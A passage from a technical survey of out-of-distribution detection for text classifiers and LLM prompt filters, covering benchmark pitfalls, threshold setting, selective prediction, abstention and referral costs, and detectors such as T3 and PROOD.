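$$(1-m) \times 1 + m \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{m}{2}.$$

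RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score reached 98.4%. A perfect detector would get the same score if 32 of the 1,000 OOD requests (3.2%) were mislabeled. Nobody has shown that so many are, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that the detector made real mistakes too. Still, even ten wrong labels would lower a perfect detector's score by half a point, which is as large as many of the differences between recent methods.

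The size of the test set also adds uncertainty. At an FPR95 of 7.3%, sampling 1,000 requests gives a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points. Repeating the training ten times doesn't reduce this error, because every run is tested on the same requests.

### Settings chosen with OOD data

Many detectors have settings, such as the number of neighbours, the layer or the amount of noise in a background model. If researchers choose these settings using OOD examples from the same source as the test set, the result overstates how well the detector would do on text that nobody anticipated. CLINC150 and ROSTD make this easy because they include OOD requests for validation, 100 in CLINC150 and about 1,500 in ROSTD.

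An experiment on images in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an idea of how much it helps to know the OOD data in advance. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues computed principal components from both ID and OOD images, then kept the number of components that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, but components chosen for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

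Chen and colleagues gave the frozen and fine-tuned scores equal weight in GNOME because, they argued, nobody can tune the weights without knowing the OOD data. Baran and colleagues used the settings recommended in the original papers, but most of those papers dealt with images, so the settings may not suit text. This may partly explain why DICE, which drops some of the classification layer's weights, had an AUROC of only 34.6% when the ID posts were about computers and the OOD posts about politics.

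### Comparing results from different papers

Two groups can use the same dataset names and still run different tests. Chen et al. and Baran et al. both fine-tuned RoBERTa-base and averaged five runs. The table gives their FPR95.

| ID text | OOD text | kNN, Chen (%) | kNN, Baran (%) | MSP, Chen (%) | MSP, Baran (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | SST-2 | 56.8 | 12.5 | 79.2 | 65.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 87.9 | 88.3 | 90.5 | 77.7 |
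| NewsCategory | Other classes | 56.5 | 73.9 | 72.2 | 82.3 |

The 44-point difference in the top row is far larger than the gain from most new methods. One likely reason for the difference is that the two studies used different versions of SST-2. Chen and colleagues used about 9,600 texts averaging 19 tokens, and Baran and colleagues used about 68,000 averaging 9.5 words. The groups also trained for different lengths of time and divided NewsCategory differently, with five ID classes in one study and seven in the other.

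Comparisons within a paper are safer. In five of the six pairs of results above, kNN did better than MSP. The exception is Baran and colleagues' test with SST-2 as ID text and IMDB as OOD text, where the result depends on the measure. kNN had the higher AUROC, 87.2% against 83.2%, but its FPR95 was more than ten points worse. This can happen if slightly more than 5% of the ID texts get very high OOD scores, which push the threshold above the scores of most OOD texts.

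### Test data in the pretraining corpus

Pretraining corpora come largely from the web, and so do many OOD test sets, so a model's pretraining data may already include the test texts. These texts still count as OOD, because the classifier's labelled data define what is in-distribution.

Contamination can still distort the estimate of how well the detector will work on new text. The likely effect depends on the score:

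- A base model gives memorised text a high likelihood, so raw likelihood would make OOD text look too familiar.
- The ratio of base to fine-tuned likelihood could err the other way. Suppose a memorised 20-token review has a log-likelihood of −1.0 per token under the base model, and fine-tuning on ID text weakens the memory so that the figure becomes −1.5. The log ratio is then 10. An unseen review with −4.0 and −4.1 would score only 2.
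- Embeddings may represent familiar OOD text more distinctly, which would help distance scores.
- A prompted LLM might have seen the test requests together with their "out of scope" labels, in which case it could recall the answer.

The clearest evidence comes from images. Yucen Lily Li and colleagues found that AUROC rose sharply when a model's pretraining data included the collection the OOD images came from, although accuracy on ID images hardly changed. Those models had probably also learned labels for the OOD classes, so pretraining on unlabelled text may have a smaller effect.

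Release dates can help rule out contamination. RoBERTa appeared in July 2019 and the CLINC150 paper in September, so contamination almost certainly doesn't explain RoBERTa's strong results on that dataset. Qwen3 and Claude are much newer and could have been trained on every request in it. SST-2, IMDB and 20 Newsgroups are older than all the transformers in these studies, so dates cannot rule out contamination for them. Contamination is less of a problem when comparing two scores from one network than when comparing an old network with a new one.

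Private data offer another check. In Sali and Toraman's tests, GPT-4o, given only the intent names, averaged an F1 for OOD requests of 82.2% on three public datasets and 81.1% on three in-house ones. The similar scores are mildly reassuring, but the datasets may differ in difficulty. A better test would be to write new OOD requests in the style of CLINC150 and see whether detection gets worse.

### Do the methods answer the wrong question?

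Better benchmarks would not satisfy Yucen Lily Li and colleagues, who argue that the usual methods are flawed in principle. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A classifier trained only on ID classes learns features that tell those classes apart. It has no reason to learn the features that would reveal something new.
2. Distance scores measure whether an embedding is far from the training embeddings, but an OOD input can lie close to them.
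3. MSP, energy and similar scores measure doubt about the label. An ambiguous ID input causes doubt, and an OOD input may cause none.
4. Larger models, combined scores and training on outliers don't change what the scores measure.

They conclude that these methods will always make errors that no adjustment can remove, because none of them estimates the probability that an input comes from a different distribution.

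Most of the evidence comes from images. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same embeddings as cats, and the Mahalanobis score's AUROC for dogs was 53.7%. To find the limit for any distance score, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of both ID and OOD images. Even with the largest model they tested, this classifier's AUROC was below 95% on a hard near-OOD dataset. Scores computed using only ID data did worse still. Photographs that fit several ID labels made the classifier so uncertain that logit-based scores could barely distinguish them from OOD images, with AUROCs of around 60%.

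The only text experiment used BART, a transformer, fine-tuned on MNLI. When the OOD texts were SNLI sentence pairs, FPR95 was between 95.0% and 95.7% for four logit-based scores. When they came from QNLI, where the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, FPR95 was between 82.6% and 88.4% in the detailed results, though the main text gives a figure above 92%.

These results are very poor, but they support only the claim about uncertainty about labels. SNLI has the same three labels as MNLI, so a classifier may be both confident and correct on SNLI sentence pairs. The experiment did not include a distance score.

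Balachandran provides more relevant evidence for text, from tests with RoBERTa. A classifier trained on labelled OOD examples measured how much information was available for detection, and distance scores measured how much of it a detector could use without such examples. The table gives AUROC.

| ID text | OOD text | Mahalanobis (%) | kNN (%) | With OOD labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 20 Newsgroups | 92.7 | 92.4 | 99.4 |
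| SST-2 | AGNews | 94.0 | 92.8 | 97.2 |
| SST-2 | MNLI | 89.8 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Other newsgroups | Mac hardware posts | 51.4 | 57.1 | 88.2 |

The last column isn't a strict upper limit, because that classifier used measurements of how the embedding changes when parts of the network are switched off. For the Mac posts, Balachandran also trained a classifier directly on the embeddings, and it reached 91%. The embeddings therefore contained the information, but the distance scores missed most of it, as Yucen Lily Li and colleagues would predict for near-OOD text. For text from other datasets, the gap is small.

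The best reply to Yucen Lily Li and colleagues is that their first premise fits a network trained from scratch better than a pretrained one. RoBERTa learned a great deal about language before it was trained on any intent labels, and training on many intents adds distinctions that help it detect unsupported ones. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally improves detection but deny that it removes the underlying problem.

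Nor does a score have to equal the probability of being OOD in order to be useful. They give an example in which a worse model of the ID data is a better detector. ID points follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD points follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. An accurate model of the ID data flags points far from 0 on either side. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it flag large values instead, which works better here. If $p = \Phi(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.921$ is the chance that a random OOD point is larger than a random ID point, the misplaced model has an AUROC of $p$, or 92.1%. The accurate model has an AUROC of

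$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 \approx 0.855.$$

But if the OOD points had a mean of −2, the accurate model would still score 85.5%, while the misplaced one would score 7.9%. Someone who doesn't know where the OOD points lie should prefer the accurate model.

A method designed to measure more directly how likely a text is to be OOD can still do worse in practice. The likelihood ratio is one such method, but on CLINC150 the version that Zhang and colleagues computed with Llama 2 did worse than Mahalanobis distance with RoBERTa, which had the advantage of intent labels.

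Some of the image findings may not carry over to text. Gradually replacing the estimated covariance with one that treats all directions alike steadily improved detection on ImageNet. But on intent data, Podolskiy and colleagues found that Euclidean distance, which also treats all directions alike, did far worse than the Mahalanobis score.

The argument shows that no score computed from in-distribution data alone comes with a guarantee. Good results on one kind of out-of-distribution text are not evidence of good results on another. For example, detection fails almost completely on the Mac hardware posts.

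### Natural and gradual shifts

In most benchmarks, a text clearly comes from either the ID source or a different one, but real shifts are often more gradual. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested classifiers that distinguish AI-written text from human text. Those trained on human writing from 2010 increasingly mistook human writing from later years, up to 2020, for AI-written text. They also did poorly on text from language models absent from their training data. The study measured classification and ways to adapt to the shift, so it doesn't show whether an OOD score would have detected the shift.

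*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures natural shifts in the prompts people give a deployed LLM, without needing labels. It too evaluates the model's performance, not whether a detector can pick out individual prompts.

*Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts* (2026) compares OOD detectors under several kinds of shift, but for program code. Changes of author or date mostly had little effect on the models' performance, but a change of programming language lowered the share of exactly correct code translations by up to 67.7 percentage points. If prose behaves similarly, a classifier can handle many natural shifts, and a detector that flags them will reject correct answers.

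For topic classification, researchers could use NewsCategory, which contains headlines from 2012 to 2022. They could train a classifier on the early years and track its accuracy and OOD scores through the later ones. AUROC would be awkward here because no particular year separates in-distribution headlines from out-of-distribution ones. Plotting the scores against accuracy year by year would show whether the scores change when the classifier starts to fail.

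## From a score to a decision to abstain or ask a person

The system can use a detection score only after someone chooses the threshold at which it stops answering. The best threshold depends on how often OOD text arrives and how harmful a wrong answer would be.

### Setting a threshold from in-distribution text

Developers usually set the threshold to accept 95% of ID texts, and they need ID texts held out of training to do this. Fine-tuning pulls the training texts towards their class means, so a threshold set on those texts would be too low, and more than 5% of new ID texts would exceed it.

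A small sample makes the threshold imprecise. With a 5% target and $n$ held-out texts, the false alarm rate has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/n}$. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points for the 3,000 valid requests in CLINC150's validation set, but 2.2 points for 100 requests. A threshold set for 5% using 100 requests could easily give an actual rate anywhere from 1% to 9%.

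The chi-square conversion in *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) could provide a cut-off without held-out text, but only if the embeddings are close to Gaussian.

Even a precise threshold controls only the false alarm rate. At a threshold that accepts 95% of valid text, RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score catches 92.7% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same kind of detector, fine-tuned on short film reviews, caught fewer than 9% of long ones. A developer could not have predicted this difference from the in-distribution scores. The false alarm rate can also change if valid messages change, for instance when a new group of customers phrases the same requests differently.

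### How many flags are right

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 messages, of which 2% are OOD. Its detector catches 95% of the OOD messages and wrongly flags 6.8% of the valid ones, the rate Podolskiy and colleagues reported for RoBERTa with the Mahalanobis score on CLINC150. The detector then flags 190 of the 200 OOD messages and about 666 of the 9,800 valid ones, so only about 22% of its flags are correct.

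If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are OOD, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this formula to the same detector with different shares of OOD text. The top row uses the share in CLINC150's test set.

| Share of messages that are OOD | OOD messages caught, per 10,000 | Valid messages flagged, per 10,000 | Flags that are right |
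|---|---|---|---|
| 18.2% | 1,727 | 556 | 76% |
| 10% | 950 | 612 | 61% |
| 2% | 190 | 666 | 22% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 677 | 7% |

If 2% of messages are OOD, a detector that catches 95% of them needs a false alarm rate of 1.9% for half its flags to be right. Setting the threshold on ID text to give a 5% false alarm rate helps only a little. Out of 10,000 messages, the detector then catches about 185 OOD messages and flags 490 valid ones, so 27% of its flags are right.

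Staff who check the flagged messages will soon learn how many flags are right, but it is much harder to learn how many OOD messages the detector misses. In the 2% example, the system accepts about 9,144 messages, including 10 that are OOD, so a reviewer would have to read roughly 900 accepted messages to find one miss.

### Unfamiliar text and likely errors

A system can also abstain because its answer is probably wrong, even if the text is familiar. Researchers call this selective prediction. The model gives each prediction a confidence $c$ and answers only if $c$ is at least a threshold $\gamma$. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering $\gamma$ raises coverage and usually risk.

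When a request matches no supported intent, every possible answer is wrong, so rejecting unfamiliar text also means rejecting likely errors. The two differ when the text is unfamiliar but the classes are unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues trained BERT on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model was 81.4% accurate on new telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. A perfect OOD detector would reject every letter, even though the classifier was right about as often on letters as on the transcripts the detector would accept. It would also accept every telephone transcript, including the 19% that the classifier got wrong.

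Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) measured how much this difference matters in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT on SQuAD, where each answer is a span of a given passage, and tested it on an equal mix of questions from SQuAD and one of five other datasets. BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly and 18% to 48% of the others, depending on the dataset.

They then trained a small model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. It used only the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Its training data combined SQuAD questions with questions from a second dataset, which always differed from the dataset in the test. For comparison, they trained an outlier detector of the same type, on the same features and data, to predict whether a question came from SQuAD. The table shows the share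 of questions each method could answer while keeping a given accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of other datasets.

| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy (%) | Coverage at 90% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 37.9 | 14.3 |
| BERT's top probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Calibrator trained only on SQuAD | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and a second dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
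| Perfect ranking of BERT's answers | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The calibrator and the outlier detector use the same inputs and differ only in what they learned to predict, so that difference accounts for the 18-point gap between them at 80% accuracy. The outlier detector did worse than even BERT's own top probability. But it had no access to embeddings, so the experiment doesn't show how well a Mahalanobis score would have done.

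The top probability fell short because the same value corresponds to different accuracy on different text. At a probability of 0.6, BERT was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets, so any single threshold lets through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. The calibrator reduced this problem but didn't remove it. When its answers were 80% accurate overall, they were 89% accurate on SQuAD and only 60% accurate on the unfamiliar questions. Someone who mostly asks unfamiliar questions would therefore see accuracy well below 80%.

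Kamath and colleagues also found a weakness in selective prediction. They tested the calibrator on questions that look like ordinary SQuAD questions but have no answer in the passage. Using it to decide which questions to leave unanswered scored 54.0%, against 48.9% for always giving the most common response. These questions resemble near-OOD requests, so a confidence score that detects ordinary errors well can't be relied on to detect requests that nobody could classify correctly.

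### Combining distance with doubt about the label

Errors can come from unfamiliar text or from familiar text that is ambiguous, which suggests using two scores. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, combined the Mahalanobis score with one minus the top probability. If a text's distance is below a cut-off, taken from a percentile of the training distances, their method ranks it by the classifier's doubt alone. For more distant texts, it mixes two ranks:

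$$U(x) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{distance}}(x) + \alpha\,R_{\text{doubt}}(x).$$

Here $R$ is a text's rank by that score among a set of known texts, which puts the two scores on a common scale. The classifier's uncertainty still counts for distant texts because classifiers often make sensible predictions about them.

The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for a fine-tuned ELECTRA model. Lower is better, and the scale differs between datasets, so figures are comparable only within a row.

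| Dataset | Top probability | Mahalanobis | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox, toxic comments | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| Twitter, offensive tweets | 887 | 913 | 878 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| SST-5, film reviews in five grades | 446 | 459 | 434 |
| Amazon reviews | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

Distance alone was much better than the top probability on ParaDetox and much worse on the Amazon reviews. The combination was best or nearly best in every row, though several gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. It mainly protects against picking the wrong score, but it adds settings to choose.

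*To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) later compared nine methods, including this hybrid, using a multilingual BERT trained to separate simple sentences from complex ones. The classifier's F1 was 0.83 on text like its training data and 0.68 on encyclopedia articles. The top probability was a strong score on familiar text but less reliable after the change of domain. Scores that average several runs with dropout noise held up better. Abstaining on the 10% most uncertain sentences raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.85.

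### Refusing, asking and referring

Instead of answering, a system can refuse, ask the user a clarifying question or pass the message to a person. The 2% example shows how much the burdens of these options differ.

If the chatbot refuses every flagged message, it prevents 190 wrong replies but turns away 666 customers with valid requests, which is 3.5 needless refusals for each wrong reply avoided. A blanket refusal is therefore worthwhile only if a wrong reply does at least 3.5 times as much harm as a needless refusal. A payment to the wrong account might do that much harm, but a wrongly displayed balance probably doesn't.

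A clarifying question, such as "Do you want to check your balance?", adds one message for each of the 856 customers, and those with valid requests can then carry on. The question needs a "none of these" option, or it will steer people with unsupported requests towards an intent that doesn't fit. It also works only when the user is present and wants to be understood, so it can't be used for sorting archived documents or moderating abusive comments.

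Passing messages to staff gives both groups a proper answer, but staff time is expensive. If each message takes three minutes, 856 flags take about 43 hours, or 13.5 minutes for each OOD message caught. Asking customers first and referring only those who choose "none of these" could cut the total to about 9.5 hours if everyone answers correctly. Each message that staff handle also becomes a labelled example for choosing a better threshold.

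Referral is most valuable when the score picks out the cases where a person would do better than the classifier. In *Mitigating Uncertainty in Document Classification* (2019), sending 25% of documents to human experts raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.92 on a task with 20 classes. If a classifier is 78% accurate and the experts make no mistakes, sending them a random quarter would raise accuracy to only about 83.5%. Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) studied abstention for medical diagnosis, using data that included records of private outpatient visits. In diagnosis, a missed error could do far more harm than taking up a doctor's time, which would justify a much lower threshold for referral.

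### Filtering prompts by their distance from safe text

An LLM that answers almost any question has no list of supported classes. Developers can still define ID text as a collection of acceptable prompts and block any prompt that is far from that collection. *Trust The Typical* uses this approach to detect harmful prompts without training on harmful examples.

Its detector, T3, embeds each prompt with three different models. It draws a ball around every safe reference prompt, just large enough to contain that prompt's nearest neighbours, and records whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls, and how many. It then draws a ball around the new prompt, large enough to reach its nearest neighbours among the other incoming prompts, and records whether any safe prompts fall inside, and what share. Across the three embeddings, this gives 12 numbers per prompt. A one-class support vector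 machine or a mixture of Gaussians learns which combinations are normal for safe prompts.

The table shows the false alarm rate at 95% detection for the support vector version, alongside the lowest rate among the other systems tested. The reference set was about 40,000 safe prompts, except for OR-Bench, which supplied its own.

| Harmful text | T3 (%) | Best other system (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval, offensive tweets | 2.0 | 51.7 (Perspective API) |
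| Davidson, hate speech | 3.5 | 10.7 (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments | 17.2 | 14.1 (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench, harmful instructions | 17.3 | 66.5 (PolyGuard) |
| HarmBench | 58.5 | 36.0 (Llama Guard 3) |
| XSTest | 87.6 | 73.8 (Perspective API) |
| OR-Bench, toxic prompts | 25.2 | 14.8 (Llama Guard 3) |

The paper reports a 37-fold improvement on OffensEval, but that figure compares T3 with the DuoGuard system, whose result was 75.2%. Perspective API, a commercial service for scoring toxic comments, had already done better, at 51.7%.

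The best results may also be partly due to the choice of test data. The safe texts were mostly instructions to an AI assistant, while the harmful texts in several tests were tweets or online comments. T3 could score well by detecting tweets rather than harm, so it might flag harmless tweets too. On OR-Bench, where the safe and harmful prompts come from the same benchmark, the false alarm rate was more than ten times as high as on OffensEval. On pairs of acceptable and rejected replies that sometimes differ by a single word, every method performed close to chance. T3 did handle one disguised attack well, with a false alarm rate of 4.4% when harmful requests were reworded as students' questions.

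Half of T3's measurements depend on the other incoming prompts. Without those measurements, the false alarm rate on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. If 2% of prompts were harmful, about 55% of flagged prompts would be harmful at a false alarm rate of 1.6%, but only 5–9% would be at rates of 21–35%. Even when available, these measurements may work less well on live traffic. If harmful prompts are rare, the ball around one must be larger to reach its neighbours, so it is more likely to include safe prompts and make the harmful prompt look normal.

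T3 slowed text generation by 1.5% to 6% in a test using a generating model with only 125 million parameters. This result is weak evidence of the delay on a busy server running a large model.

### Using the reply as evidence

Tint (2025) argues in *PROOD* that a prompt alone is often ambiguous. For example, a question about killing a child may be a violent request or may be about a "child process" in an operating system, and the model's reply usually shows which.

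PROOD starts from a short description of the unwanted prompts, such as "impossible to answer". Llama 3 writes 200 prompts that fit the description and 200 that don't, then answers them all. For each pair, PROOD joins the embeddings of prompt and reply into one vector $z$ and fits one Gaussian to each group. The score for a new pair is

$$\Lambda(z) = \log\frac{p_{\text{unwanted}}(z)}{p_{\text{other}}(z)},$$

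which is a likelihood ratio with a separate model for each kind of unwanted text. To keep the number of parameters manageable, the covariance matrix includes only the variances and the covariance between matching dimensions of the prompt and the reply. With a full matrix, F1 fell to zero.

The system updates the score as the LLM writes its reply and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction. If the evidence is still inconclusive after 20 tokens, it accepts the prompt. Each description has its own score, so developers can set a different response for each one. Tint suggests an error message for junk text and a security alert for an attempted attack.

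| Test | PROOD, F1 (%) | COOD, F1 (%) | GPT-4, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, questions needing unavailable tools | 98.7 | 94.3 | 80.5 |
| OR-Bench, ten kinds of toxic prompt | 92.7 | 89.1 | 91.1 |
| AdvBench | 93.4 | 87.1 | 78.4 |

COOD, an earlier detector that compares the prompt with generated examples, has a reported AUROC of 82.1% and an FPR95 of 7.8% on AdvBench. These figures can't both be right, because a detector that catches 95% of one group while wrongly flagging 7.8% of the other must have an AUROC of at least $0.95 \times 0.922$, or 87.6%. The size of PROOD's advantage over COOD is therefore uncertain.

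PROOD also needs someone to name each kind of unwanted prompt in advance, a limitation it shares with training on LLM-written outliers. T3 avoids this by describing only what is acceptable, but as a result it treats every unusual prompt as suspect.

Other filters apply familiar scores to the same problem. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) computes perplexity and Mahalanobis distance over whole conversations, including the assistant's messages. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) flags prompts with a high OOD score and then learns from them. Its learning test used only 992 attacks that the detector had correctly identified, so it doesn't cover what happens after a missed attack or a false alarm. Filters of this kind guarantee nothing about the prompts they accept. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) contrasts them with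 its own method, whose guarantees on a model's behaviour hold for every input.

### Evidence from systems in use

The studies closest to real use, by Sali and Toraman and by Zaera and colleagues, tested detectors on requests from working chatbots. Their F1 scores show how well the detectors sorted those requests, but not whether customers rephrased a rejected request, gave up or waited for a member of staff.

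WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* blocks prompts that aren't similar enough to a list of allowed phrases. Its documentation gives an example for a coding assistant with four allowed phrases, including "write code" and "debug this function", and a similarity threshold of 0.60 that the developer can adjust.

A cosine threshold such as 0.60 is meaningful only for a particular embedding model. It would accept practically everything with RoBERTa-large, whose embeddings lie in a narrow cone, and could reject many valid prompts with LLaMA-7B, whose embeddings are more spread out. The developer could score a few hundred genuine coding questions to see how many the filter blocks, and would have to repeat this whenever the embedding model changed.
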